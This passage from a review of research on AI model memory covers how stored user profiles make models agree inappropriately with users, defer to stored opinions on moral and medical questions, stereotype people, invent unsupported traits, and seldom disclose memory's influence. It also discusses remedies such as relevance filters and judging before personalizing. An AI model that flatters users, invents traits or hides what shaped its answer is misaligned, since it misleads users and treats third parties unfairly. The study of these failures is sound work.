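Comparing the two profiles isolates the effect of the match between profile and message. A profile of the wrong person changed little, though it was about as long as a profile of the right person and looked much like it. Long unrelated text slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Jain and colleagues found a different result with Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so unrelated text doesn't seem to have a general effect in the user's favor.

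When the profile matches the message, the model may defer because the profile identifies who is asking, or because it makes the claim look more plausible. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers wrote each message to suit its user, so the matching profile is also the one most closely related to the subject. For example, a user whose profile mentions a preference for natural remedies might write a message doubting a prescription.

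The result suggests that most of the user's forty stored facts, such as her diet and her half marathon, would do little to make the assistant judge her colleague more harshly. The worrying ones are the few that fit her side of the story, such as a note that she values punctuality above everything else.

The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Personal conversation had an effect even when it came from a different user, so a model may also become more agreeable just because the preceding text is personal.

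Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for the tendency's origin in training. Developers train models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, and a common theory is that people reward flattery. In three collections of such choices, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The instructions for automated graders may also contribute. When the researchers trained a small model with graders that rewarded values such as supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the graders rewarded the opposite.

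### Objections to the evidence

Most of these results depend on one language model classifying another model's answers. Jain and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and its labels matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time. Random errors would make the difference between two conditions look smaller, but errors that become more common with memory could make it look larger, for instance if the judge misclassified a warm, personal tone as a verdict of not guilty. Jain and colleagues checked the judge on 300 answers, which models had written either without context or with a student's conversation. They did not check it on answers written with a memory profile, where the effect was largest. The study by Bensal and colleagues avoids this problem because it used no judge.

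Another weakness is that most of the experiments used invented users. Only Jain and colleagues used real people's histories, and they had just 38 students and a simple method of writing profiles. The simulated users in the other experiments mostly state their beliefs plainly, but plainly stated beliefs are seldom found in real memories. Going by the donated ChatGPT memories described earlier, only about two of the user's forty facts would record a belief about anything, and probably neither would concern her colleague. So the large effects of stored opinions are real but may arise in few conversations.

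None of the experiments tested the best assistants of December 2026, and newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change when given a profile of the user's personality, but the later GPT-5.2 deferred to the user on 41.2% of moral questions when a note contained the user's opinion. The experiments differ in too many ways to rank the two models. But they suggest that a model can ignore one kind of memory and still defer to another, so a good result with personality profiles is weak evidence that a model is safe with stored opinions.

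Reddit readers are not an authority on right and wrong either. In one of the ten scenarios, the user lives with a friend, comes home from work to find the friend's guests there until seven in the evening, and asks whether it is wrong to want some quiet. Many sensible people would say no, especially since the rewriting removed details that may have counted against the original writer. So the rates without context, from 30% to 73%, probably include some reasonable disagreement. But that disagreement can't explain why the same model excused the user more often in the same scenarios once it had a profile.

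Knowing the user should sometimes change the verdict. If she asks whether she was selfish to skip a wedding, and the assistant's memory shows that she was in the hospital that week, it should tell her she wasn't selfish. In the experiment with students, memories could seldom excuse anyone this way, because the scenarios hadn't happened to the students. In real use they often could, so a test that counted every change in the user's favor as sycophancy would penalize an assistant for good judgment.

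Relevant memories should sometimes count against the user too. If she had promised the bride she would come, and had broken the same promise to two other friends that year, the assistant should judge her more harshly than it would without its notes. Jain and colleagues tested five models with a user's conversation or profile, and every significant change they found was in the user's favor.

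## Memory that leads a model to stereotype people or invent traits

Remembered details about a user can also distort an assistant's judgments. Suppose the assistant has stored that the user is 61, grew up poor and works as a nurse. It may stereotype her, interpreting the same situation differently than it would for a young banker. It may invent traits, such as assuming she is caring and bad with computers when nothing she has said supports either. It may also carry over a prejudice, so that if she once complained that young coworkers are lazy, it judges a young colleague more harshly months later.

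*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) defines stereotypical bias as using someone's demographic group to draw unwarranted inferences about that person. Some inferences from group membership are warranted. For example, the user's age is evidence about when she will retire, but not about why her colleague missed two deadlines.

### The same scenario with different users

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard psychological test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model has to choose whether he most likely feels pride, relief, joy, hope or guilt. The accepted answer is joy. The researchers also put a profile of the user in the model's instructions. Kevin isn't the user, so the profile should not affect the answer.

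The researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 profiles. In one pair, the advantaged historian holds an endowed chair at an Ivy League university and owns a Georgian townhouse, while the disadvantaged one teaches at three community colleges and sells plasma to pay for access to sources. They dropped nine of the 42 questions because raters thought people from different backgrounds might reasonably answer them differently. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

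| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

The difference between advantaged and disadvantaged users was statistically significant in seven of the 15 models. Six of these scored about 1 to 5 points higher with advantaged users, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 7 points higher with disadvantaged users. The test had 33 questions, so a 5-point difference is fewer than two questions.

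In some models, having any profile mattered much more than whose profile it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points with an advantaged user and 14 with a disadvantaged one, so distraction accounted for most of its loss and status for only about 3 points. In DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, status accounted for more than half of the loss with disadvantaged users. Fang and colleagues also tested two models with an unrelated conversation in place of the profile, and both scored lower than with a profile. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 69% to 44%. GPT-OSS 20B, which had improved with a profile, fell from 64% to 44%.

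The models' written reasoning suggests how profiles cause errors. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning used profile details in 71% of its wrong answers with disadvantaged users and 93% with advantaged ones. GPT-OSS's reasoning used them in less than 4% of its wrong answers.

A second experiment varied only age, gender, religion and ethnicity, and the direction of the bias depended on the model. Mistral Large 2 was 6 points less accurate when the user was Muslim than when the user was Christian. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 was 3 points more accurate for Muslim users, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Fang and colleagues also added a statement about the user's income, education or disability to ten profiles of this kind. None of the statements made a significant difference in the three models tested, but ten profiles may be too few to detect a small effect. The status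 gap may therefore depend on long, one-sided profiles like those of the two historians. Real ChatGPT memories are mostly preferences and goals, so they may produce a smaller gap.

Evidence from real conversations also suggests that group differences are small. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, placing a real person's earlier conversation before questions about salary, benefits, medicine, law and politics. Where the recommended salary differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was about 5 percentage points.

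Yet two individual conversations could move the recommended salary by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation, such as travel or a job search, predicted the answer better than the user's group did. This is still distortion, because an old chat about travel is no evidence of what a public relations job pays. But the distortion is mostly erratic, and group averages largely hide it.

The models may have had trouble telling which group a user belonged to. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked the stronger Kimi K2.6 to guess seven characteristics, and only its guesses for gender and English proficiency did better than always choosing the most common group. A memory profile can remove this protection against stereotyping by stating the user's age and job.

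### Traits that nothing in the record supports

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduced MirageBench, which measures how often models make unsupported claims about users. Each of 150 invented users reveals three facts about themselves. One user, for example, is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over her coffee. The model then does six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a letter of recommendation and guessing what stresses them most.

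A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four categories. A grounded claim restates a fact, and a reasonable one goes a single commonsense step beyond it. A stereotyped claim relies on the user's group or occupation, such as a modern, functional apartment for the software engineer. A fabricated claim has no basis. The model agreed with a human rater 95% of the time on whether a claim was acceptable (grounded or reasonable).

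All 12 models made unacceptable claims, at rates from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the small Qwen3-8B. On average, 31.1% of claims were fabricated and only 10.5% were stereotyped, so checking only for stereotypes would miss about three quarters of the unacceptable claims.

These rates don't measure how often assistants hold false beliefs about their users, because several of the tasks practically require invention. A model asked to describe an apartment it knows nothing about can only guess, and 58% of its claims there were unacceptable, compared with 27% for the birthday present. The question about stress is closer to a real judgment, and 40% of the claims in those answers were unacceptable. When Sun and colleagues asked only what could be inferred from the three facts, the judge found fewer than 5% of the inferences incorrect. Only about 9% of the notes in real ChatGPT memories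 were poorly supported, which also suggests that models invent less when saving notes about users than when asked to make up details.

An invented trait does more harm once the system stores it. If an assistant infers that a user is caring because she is a nurse and saves this, it may later treat "nurse" and "caring" as separate evidence, although the second came entirely from the first. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had models update a memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept this even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The growth is weak evidence, since the pilot covered two users and the researchers told models to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them. Keeping the "urban professional lifestyle" entry is harder to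 justify, because a new message did contradict it.

Having models check their own claims is a possible safeguard, but the results can mislead anyone comparing models. Qwen3-8B classified only 13% of its claims as unacceptable, the lowest share of any model, while the judge's figure for Qwen3-8B was the highest. Kimi K2.5 classified 58% of its claims as unacceptable, the highest share of any model, while the judge's figure was 43%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the rankings from the models' own ratings and the judge's was −0.60. With so few models, this estimate is uncertain (95% interval −0.90 to 0.06), and there may be no reversal.

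When a model classifies the claims in its own answers, the results depend on how strictly it applies the categories as well as on what it invented. A lenient model labels nearly everything reasonable and so looks safe. Models also differ in how they split their answers into claims. GPT-5.5 counted about 34 claims in an average answer where the judge counted 12, so their percentages describe different sets of claims.

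The strictness of a model's check matters less when comparing answers from the same model, because it is roughly the same for every answer. Sun and colleagues compared pairs of answers by the same model, one with more unsupported claims than usual and one with fewer. The model's own check correctly picked out the answer with more unsupported claims in 58% to 83% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could therefore use such a check to find a model's most doubtful notes, but not to decide which model makes the fewest unsupported claims.

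### Prejudice that carries over

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested whether a user's prejudiced remarks affect later judgments about other people. Six models with three memory systems each answered 100 exam questions from a simulated user. The researchers rewrote up to 30% of the questions to include a prejudice. For example, the user might mention an older coworker who was "stuck in old ways" before asking for help with the problem.

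Every 20 questions, the models rated people from 0 to 100 on measures such as expected salary and trustworthiness. The people's qualifications were identical and only their group differed. Ma and colleagues measured the bias as

spread = √[Σ (group's average score − overall average)² ÷ number of groups]

If two groups average 60 and 50, the spread is 5. A model that ignores group membership has a spread of 0.

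After 80 questions at the highest rate of prejudiced remarks, DeepSeek-V3.1's average spread grew by 1.72 to 5.65, depending on the memory system. With only two groups, an increase of 5.65 would widen the gap between them by 11 points. Claude 3 Haiku's spread grew by 0.23 to 2.43, and the curves for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly flat. The small Llama-3.2-3B was also resistant, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its lower sensitivity to context.

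The prejudice also spread to other groups. When the researchers planted remarks about only one characteristic, bias on the others increased in 70% of comparisons. This effect is weaker than the figure suggests, because random changes would increase bias in about half of comparisons, and the count includes even tiny increases. Remarks about age often reduced other biases.

The stored remarks seem to cause much of the growth. When a second copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged prejudiced memories before the first copy used them, the increase fell from 5.65 to 2.55. But memory was not the main source of bias in every area. Before any conversation, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored high-income people 41 points above low-income people on a measure of credit and trust. Income is some evidence of whether a person can repay a loan, so not all of that gap is prejudice.

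The experiment shows that prejudice can build up when users express a lot of it, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Few people express a prejudice in three of every ten messages. The model may also be deferring to the user's opinion, as in the sycophancy experiments, rather than developing its own bias.

A model's earlier verdicts can also carry over into its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge computer code, online comments and meals after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The run shifted the next verdict by about 5 percentage points on average, and by about twice as much when the model had been unsure. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. All the verdicts were in one conversation and none concerned a person's character, so the result applies to stored judgments of colleagues only by analogy.

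### When details weaken a stereotype

More information about a person can also make stereotyping less likely. In 1980, Anne Locksley and colleagues studied the belief that men are more assertive than women. After people read about a single occasion when a man or woman had behaved assertively or passively, the person's sex had almost no effect on how assertive they judged that person to be. Psychologists call such facts individuating information.

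Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard reviewed research of this kind in 1996 and concluded that information about an individual usually affects judgments more than stereotypes do, but that a stereotype can change how people interpret that information. People may see the same shove as playful or violent depending on the social group of the person who gives it. A stereotype is less likely to change how people interpret a clear fact than an ambiguous one.

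A detail can weaken a stereotype by diluting it or by replacing it. Suppose a judge who knows only that one student is affluent and another is low-income gives them a 60% and a 40% chance of finishing college. The judge then reads six irrelevant facts about each student and averages them with the original estimate, counting each fact as 50%. The estimates become 51.4% and 48.6%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 3. This dilution makes the judge treat the two students more equally, but it would weaken good evidence just as much.

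Suppose income predicts finishing college only because it is associated with grades. Once the judge knows that the two students have the same grades, income adds no information (its likelihood ratio is 1), so both students should get the same estimate. The gap disappears because the judge has replaced the stereotype with better information, and the judge can still tell strong students from weak ones by their grades.

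A study of educational advice supports replacement. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had six models act as school counselors, read descriptions of students and answer questions about them on a scale from 1 to 4. Each description had 15 versions. One referred only to "a student", and the others added a label such as "low-income" or "Asian female". The study measured bias as the difference between a model's answers for the labeled and unlabeled versions.

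The average size of the bias was 0.19 with vague descriptions, such as "hardworking and engaged in class", and 0.07 with concrete metrics, such as grades and attendance. The drop was larger for social class labels than for race labels. When given only a label, models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than an unlabeled student's and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher, a gap of nearly one point.

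In at least one case, adding background without metrics did not dilute the label's effect. When models recommended colleges, Asian women got ratings 0.36 above the unlabeled student's when only the label was given, and 0.46 above when background such as the student's year in school was added. This is one group in one kind of decision, but it suggests that the relevance of the added facts matters more than their number.

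Some results differed from the averages. DeepSeek Reasoner's bias stayed at 0.29 when the description included average grades. Grades reversed the bias instead of removing it when models judged whether a student's difficulties came from lack of effort. Models blamed immigrant students more than unlabeled ones after a vague positive description (−0.25) and less once they saw average grades (+0.30). Much of the bias with vague negative descriptions also favored the labeled students, so the 0.19 figure includes bias for them as well as against them.

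The answer format may exaggerate the benefit of concrete facts. Models could choose only one of four letters, so a slight bias toward one group might not change their choice when the grades made one answer clear.

MirageBench similarly found that models made unacceptable claims less often about users whose details contradicted a stereotype, such as a kindergarten teacher who deadlifts 500 pounds, than about users whose details fit one (37.0% compared with 44.8%). All 12 models showed this difference. But the rate was 43.9% for users with no strong link to a stereotype, so details seem to help mainly when they conflict with what the model would otherwise assume.

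### Group labels and specific facts

These results suggest that specific, relevant facts about the person being judged make a model rely less on group membership, while a profile that states little besides the group makes it rely on that more. For example, if a user asks whether she is ready to lead a bigger team, a record of the projects she has run should leave the model little reason to consider her age. If her profile says only "61, nurse, working-class background", the model has almost nothing to use except her age, job and class.

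*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two directly. Seven models predicted how 1,000 real people had answered a survey of values. They were given either a list of facts about the person, such as age, education and occupation, or a conversation in which the person seemed to mention the same facts while asking for advice. The researchers counted how often the predicted answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's real answers were. The rate was 66% with the list and 44% with the conversation, compared with about 50% for another randomly chosen member of the group. The size of the drop varied by model, from 81% to 32% for GPT-5.1 but only from 83% to 72% for Qwen2.5-72B.

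Zhong and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that conversations preserve more of the individual than a list of facts does. GPT-5 wrote the conversations from the same list, so they contained no further information about the real person's values. GPT-5.1's predictions were also less accurate with the conversations. They correlated with people's real answers at 0.54 to 0.57, compared with 0.61 with the list. The predictions had become less typical of the group but no closer to the person's own answers. A group-typical answer is also not necessarily a mistake when the model has so little information about a person.

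There is fairly good evidence that concrete facts reduce reliance on a group label. A large experiment on models agrees with decades of research on people, though one of the six models was a clear exception. It is less certain that labels in a stored profile cause stereotyping. Labels had large effects on the school counselors when there was little other information, but in the emotional test some labels had no measurable effect and others helped or hurt depending on the model. No study here gave a model a realistic memory profile and varied group labels and relevant facts separately.

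The school experiment also used concrete facts and a label that described the same person. When the user asks about her colleague, a detailed record of her own work doesn't stop the assistant from stereotyping him, though it may stop the assistant from stereotyping her. To avoid stereotyping him, the assistant needs facts about his work, such as that he was covering two jobs when he missed the deadlines.

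## Choosing which memories may enter a judgment

Designers can try to stop irrelevant memories from affecting a judgment either by telling the model to disregard them or by keeping them out of its context. Psychologists have tried similar remedies on people, and withholding irrelevant facts has generally worked better than telling people to disregard them.

### Remedies tried on people

Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, ran three experiments with 259 people. Telling participants to distinguish useful facts from useless ones did not reduce dilution. Dilution disappeared only when participants removed the useless facts before making a judgment. Recognizing that a fact is irrelevant apparently does not prevent dilution if the fact stays in view.

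*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* found that a warning did prevent dilution when it undermined people's assumption that everything they read was relevant. The two results are hard to reconcile, so instructions look less dependable than removal.

Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu (2020), in *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making*, recommend remedies for hiring decisions but do not test them. The one they rate highest is to collect the same job-related information about every applicant and combine it using a simple formula. They also describe a 2015 experiment in which working adults with hiring experience said they believed information about applicants less, and were less likely to use it, when it was labeled a rumor. But when they made decisions, they gave it as much weight as the same information without that label.

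They also recommend that people "consider the opposite", which means looking for reasons why a first judgment might be wrong. In an experiment that gave people one of five thinking goals, only considering the opposite eliminated dilution, while trying to be unbiased and expecting to explain the judgment did not. This evidence is direct but thin, though there is a plausible reason why the method would work. Someone who imagines that the colleague is dependable, and then checks whether each fact would still be true, is close to working out a likelihood ratio.

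The way people express a judgment can also reduce dilution. In *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017) had auditors assess fraud risk either in probabilities or in frequencies (so many cases out of a given number). Frequencies reduced dilution but didn't eliminate it, and they helped mostly when the irrelevant facts were favorable to the client. Having to justify a judgment had worsened dilution among the students who predicted Robert's grades, but it didn't affect dilution among auditors in two earlier studies the paper describes.

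Software can exclude a fact more thoroughly than a person can disregard one they have already read, because a fact left out of the assistant's context cannot affect the answer. But removing facts can also remove evidence, and designers face that risk at every step from storing a memory to using it.

### What to store and how to summarize it

A memory system can cause problems when it first writes a note, by saving a guess as a fact or the user's opinion without the objections to it. Sun and colleagues recommend labeling each item as stated by the user, inferred from identified evidence, or generated without evidence. The assistant would then treat inferences with no link to evidence as hypotheses. Labeling keeps all the useful context, but it is unclear how much labels would change a model's answers, and the experiment on rumors gives reason to doubt that they would change them much. Deleting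 unsupported notes would be more reliable and would lose little, since only about 4% of the donated ChatGPT memories were unsupported.

Bensal and colleagues tested three ways to stop stored opinions from overriding a model's own answer. They used Mem0, the memory system with the worst results in their main experiment.

- **A warning** told the model that memories might be opinions or misconceptions, and that it should answer as a neutral third party.
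- **Including the assistant's remarks** gave the note-taking software both sides of the conversation. The researchers did this by relabeling the assistant's messages as the user's, because Mem0 records mainly what users say.
- **A prose summary** replaced the notes altogether. It kept track of who had said what and was 15% to 25% as long as the conversation.

| Memory system | Switched to the user's wrong answer (moral questions) | Switched (science and medicine) | Recall of past conversations |
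|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| With a warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's remarks | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summary did best on every measure, although its rate of 12.8% was still about twice the rate with the full conversation. In a separate test, changing the length of summaries had no consistent effect, so their content seems to matter more than their length. A summary like this would record that the user called her colleague careless and that the assistant pointed out his double workload.

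None of the three methods is ready for use as it stands. The warning slightly reduced recall. Relabeling the assistant's remarks often produced notes that combined a misconception and its correction into one self-contradictory opinion, attributed to the user. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as a user's history grows. After a year, there might be one summary in which the colleague is covering two jobs and another in which he has only one.

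The way software introduces memories also affects the model's judgments. The model switched its answer on 31.2% of moral questions when the prompt presented the notes as memories, and on 20.0% when it presented the same notes as chat history. Software can change this introduction without losing any context.

### When to retrieve a memory

Many systems retrieve the memories that most resemble the user's question. This can cause over-personalization, the use of a stored memory in an answer where it doesn't belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) measures this with 1,700 questions for 20 simulated users. In one example, an algorithm engineer asks what to do with a six-year-old nephew at the weekend, and the assistant should not bring up software.

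The memory systems retrieved notes even for questions unrelated to anything in storage. Requiring more similarity would exclude many irrelevant notes, but it would still admit those that mislead because they resemble the question, and it would block some useful ones. If the user asks about her colleague's deadlines, a note about a deadline she missed herself may look more similar than the far more useful note that he was covering two jobs.

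Hu and colleagues propose a filter called Self-ReCheck. After the usual search, a language model checks separately whether each retrieved memory would help answer the question, and only those that pass go into the context. With the small model Qwen3-8B and five memory systems, the filter improved scores for avoiding over-personalization by an average of 29%. Scores for recalling and using personal information also rose, by 3%, so the filter did not seem to discard many useful memories.

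If the 29% is a relative gain, the filter raised the average score from about 39 to 50 out of 100. The same model scored 74 without memory, so the filter would have closed about a third of the gap. The gap is larger than it would be in everyday use because human reviewers kept only questions for which the answer with memory seemed inappropriate.

### Whether to apply it

A memory can be about the right subject and still not belong in the answer. According to *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the memory may be an opinion when the question calls for facts, it may apply only to a different situation, stronger evidence may contradict it, or a newer memory may have replaced it. In each case, the model has to reason about the memory after retrieving it.

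Models are poor at choosing which memories to use. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduced RPEval, a benchmark in which a model decides whether to ignore a stored preference, let it contribute to the answer or let it determine the answer. When the preference was irrelevant, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time, while the four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. The figures only partly support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 scored 12%, below GPT-4.1 at 28% and DeepSeek-V3 at 38%, but the small Qwen2.5-7B scored lowest, at 6%.

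Part of the cause may be the way models choose words. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, irrelevant preferences in the context raised the probability of related words such as "reunion" and "lively", and the answer shifted toward a party theme. Similarly, a note that the user fears failure might make the model more likely to use the word "failing" when describing her colleague, even if it had inferred nothing about him from the note.

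Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, tries to work out what the user intended. With q for the question, m for the memories and i for a possible intention, it approximates

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

It does this in four steps:

1. It lists possible intentions, each of which uses the stored preferences differently.
2. For each intention, it imagines how the user would have worded the question and ranks the intentions by how close that wording is to the real one.
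3. It ranks the intentions again by how plausible they are given the memories alone.
4. It adds the two ranks and chooses the intention with the lowest total.

Suppose the user asks only whether her colleague is unreliable. If she had wanted the assistant to consider her fear of failure, she might have asked whether she was overreacting. Her actual question is quite different, so RP-Reasoner would probably leave out the memory of that fear.

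On questions with several stored preferences, RP-Reasoner raised the share of preferences that models handled correctly from 40% to 52%, and the share of questions on which they handled every preference correctly from 1% to 24%. Feng and colleagues also report that RP-Reasoner resolved about 80% of known failures from a large commercial assistant. In the closest result they give, the model handled 83% of individual preferences correctly with RP-Reasoner, but it already handled 55% correctly without help. Reminding the model to judge whether each memory applied lowered the share to 24%. Kemmelmeier similarly found that telling people to sort the facts did not help.

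A more basic limitation for questions that call for a judgment is that RP-Reasoner estimates what the user wants the assistant to consider, which can differ from what counts as evidence. A user looking for support may not want her colleague's double workload mentioned.

### Deciding before answering

A model may correctly classify a preference as unsuitable and still use it in an answer. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, tested four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. On one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when asked only to classify them, but used those same preferences so heavily when writing the answer that a judge scored the leakage at 9.4 out of 10.

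Jang and colleagues divide the process into knowing whether a preference applies, deciding whether to use it, and writing an answer that follows the decision. During writing, a simple classifier could still read from the models' internal activity whether a preference applied, and the answers mostly followed the decisions. But the decisions got worse when a model had to decide and answer in one response. Ministral-3-8B's rate of correct rejections fell from 84% to 19%.

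The researchers traced this to a bias toward using preferences, which they measured with the score

log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

On the same benchmark, telling Ministral-3-14B to write a personalized answer afterward raised its score by an average of 2.44, even before it wrote anything. An increase of that size multiplies the odds of using a preference by about 11, so a 10% probability becomes 56%. Telling it to write a fixed phrase instead raised the score by only 0.19. The model still ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well, so the personalization instruction lowered its threshold for using a preference more than it changed its ability to tell them apart.

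Subtracting the average shift from the score raised Ministral-3-8B's correct rejections from 15% to 71%. A simpler remedy is to have the model make its decisions in a separate request and then give it those decisions when it writes, which requires no access to its internal probabilities. On the same benchmark, this cut leakage from more than 9 out of 10 to 1.1–3.3, and the models used suitable preferences about as well as before or better. The benefit was smaller when models had to infer preferences from earlier conversations, as real memory systems often do. In that setting, leakage fell from 6.2–7.3 to 4.9–6.2.

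These tests concern preferences, not judgments about people, but Jang and colleagues expect a similar shift wherever a model judges and answers in one prompt. If they are right, asking for a judgment about the colleague and a personalized reply in the same request is a poor design.

Users seem to lose little when an assistant is more cautious about using memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past questions, some written with their stored memories and some without.

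| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers chose pairs in which memory had changed the answer substantially, so these figures do not apply to everyday questions. They also measure preference, and people can prefer a flattering answer. Automated judges chose the answers that used memory considerably more often than the participants did, so a developer who relied on those judges would overestimate the benefit of memory.

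### Two designs for the colleague question

One design filters memories by relevance. Suppose a user says her colleague has missed two deadlines and asks whether he is unreliable. A search returns six stored facts: her June complaint about the first deadline, his double workload, the date of the second deadline, the deadline she missed herself, her fear of failure and her dislike of confrontation. A model then checks each one, as Self-ReCheck does, and keeps those that seem helpful.

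A filter that checks memories one at a time can miss repetition and facts that matter only together. A good one keeps the memory of his workload and drops the memories of her fear and her own missed deadline. But it may also keep the June complaint because it is about him, even though the assistant already knows about that deadline. It may also drop the date of the second deadline, which helps him only when combined with the note that he was on leave.

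Her dislike of confrontation should affect only the advice, but a single filter must either let it into both the verdict and the advice or keep it out of both.

The other design judges first without memory, and then adapts only the wording and advice:

1. The model sees the user's message but none of her memories, and gives a verdict with its reasons. Here it puts the probability that the colleague is unreliable at 0.80.
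2. The software fixes that verdict.
3. In a separate request, the model receives the verdict and the memories. It writes a short answer, because she likes short answers, and suggests raising the matter in a written message, because she hates confrontation.
4. A final check compares the verdict in the finished answer with the original one.

Two users who describe the same events in the same words would get the same verdict, whatever their hobbies or fears. But the design doesn't stop an assistant from siding with a user because of how she tells the story today.

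"Only the wording" needs a careful definition. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, separates personalized style from personalized content, with reply length, punctuation, tone and hedging under style. Hedging shouldn't count as style if the aim is to protect a verdict. An assistant that changes "he is probably unreliable" to "he may have some trouble with deadlines" for an anxious user has changed the judgment as well as the tone. Stating the verdict as a frequency, such as 80 out of 100 similar colleagues, would make the change easier to notice.

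### When judging without memory fails

The colleague's double workload is evidence in his favor. Suppose that 60% of unreliable people and 30% of dependable ones would miss two deadlines while covering two jobs. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and the probability that he is unreliable is 0.67. If the user mentioned the colleague's workload in June but not today, an assistant that judges without memory would put that probability at 0.80 and treat him unfairly.

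An assistant can hardly answer some questions without memory. If a user asks whether she is ready to lead a bigger team, most of the evidence may be in earlier conversations about her projects. A verdict based on her latest message would be little more than a guess, and if that verdict were final, the assistant could not correct it.

The most serious failure occurs when only the user's history reveals a danger. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to stop a medication, and the assistant's memory records that she had a crisis the last time she stopped. Without that record, the model might give advice that suits most people but is wrong for her, and if the next step could change only the tone, it would not correct the advice.

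A relevance filter could also miss the crisis, especially if the note describes what happened without naming the medication. A safety check therefore needs a lower threshold than an ordinary filter. If missing a real danger is 100 times as bad as raising a needless concern, the assistant should raise the concern whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 1%. That threshold would be far too low for deciding whether the user's fear of failure is relevant to a judgment about her colleague.

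Pulipaka and colleagues test deference to the user on questions whose proper answer is neutral, factual and independent of the user's beliefs and attributes. This criterion helps to decide when to keep memory out of a judgment. The verdict on the colleague largely meets it, but the medication question does not, because the right answer depends on her medical history.

A combined design could handle both. It would first search the full history for risks to the user. The model would then judge without memory, propose specific memories that might change its verdict, and explain why each one is evidence. It would then judge again with only those memories, considered together. This process should admit his workload and exclude her diet. It needs several requests to the model for each question, and a model that misjudges what counts as evidence could still admit the wrong facts. The separate-decision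 experiment supports one part of the design, but nobody appears to have tested the whole.

### What users can see and change

When a memory affects a judgment, the assistant could give its judgment without the memory, then say how the memory changes it: "From what you told me today, he seems unreliable. You said in June that he was covering two jobs, which makes me less sure." This keeps the useful context and lets the user correct the assistant if the person now has only one job.

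Designers sometimes tell an assistant to use memories without mentioning them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, instructed its model to personalize through content and tone "rather than explicitly stating what you know". This may make conversation more natural, but it makes a memory's influence harder to notice.

Models also tend not to mention the influence. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) describes tests in which models answered financial questions after receiving a user preference that contradicted the correct answer. When the preference came through a simulated memory lookup instead of directly in the prompt, accuracy tended to fall less, but models rarely acknowledged the conflict. Software can record which memories entered the context without relying on the model's account. That record shows which memories could have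 influenced an answer, but not how much each one did.

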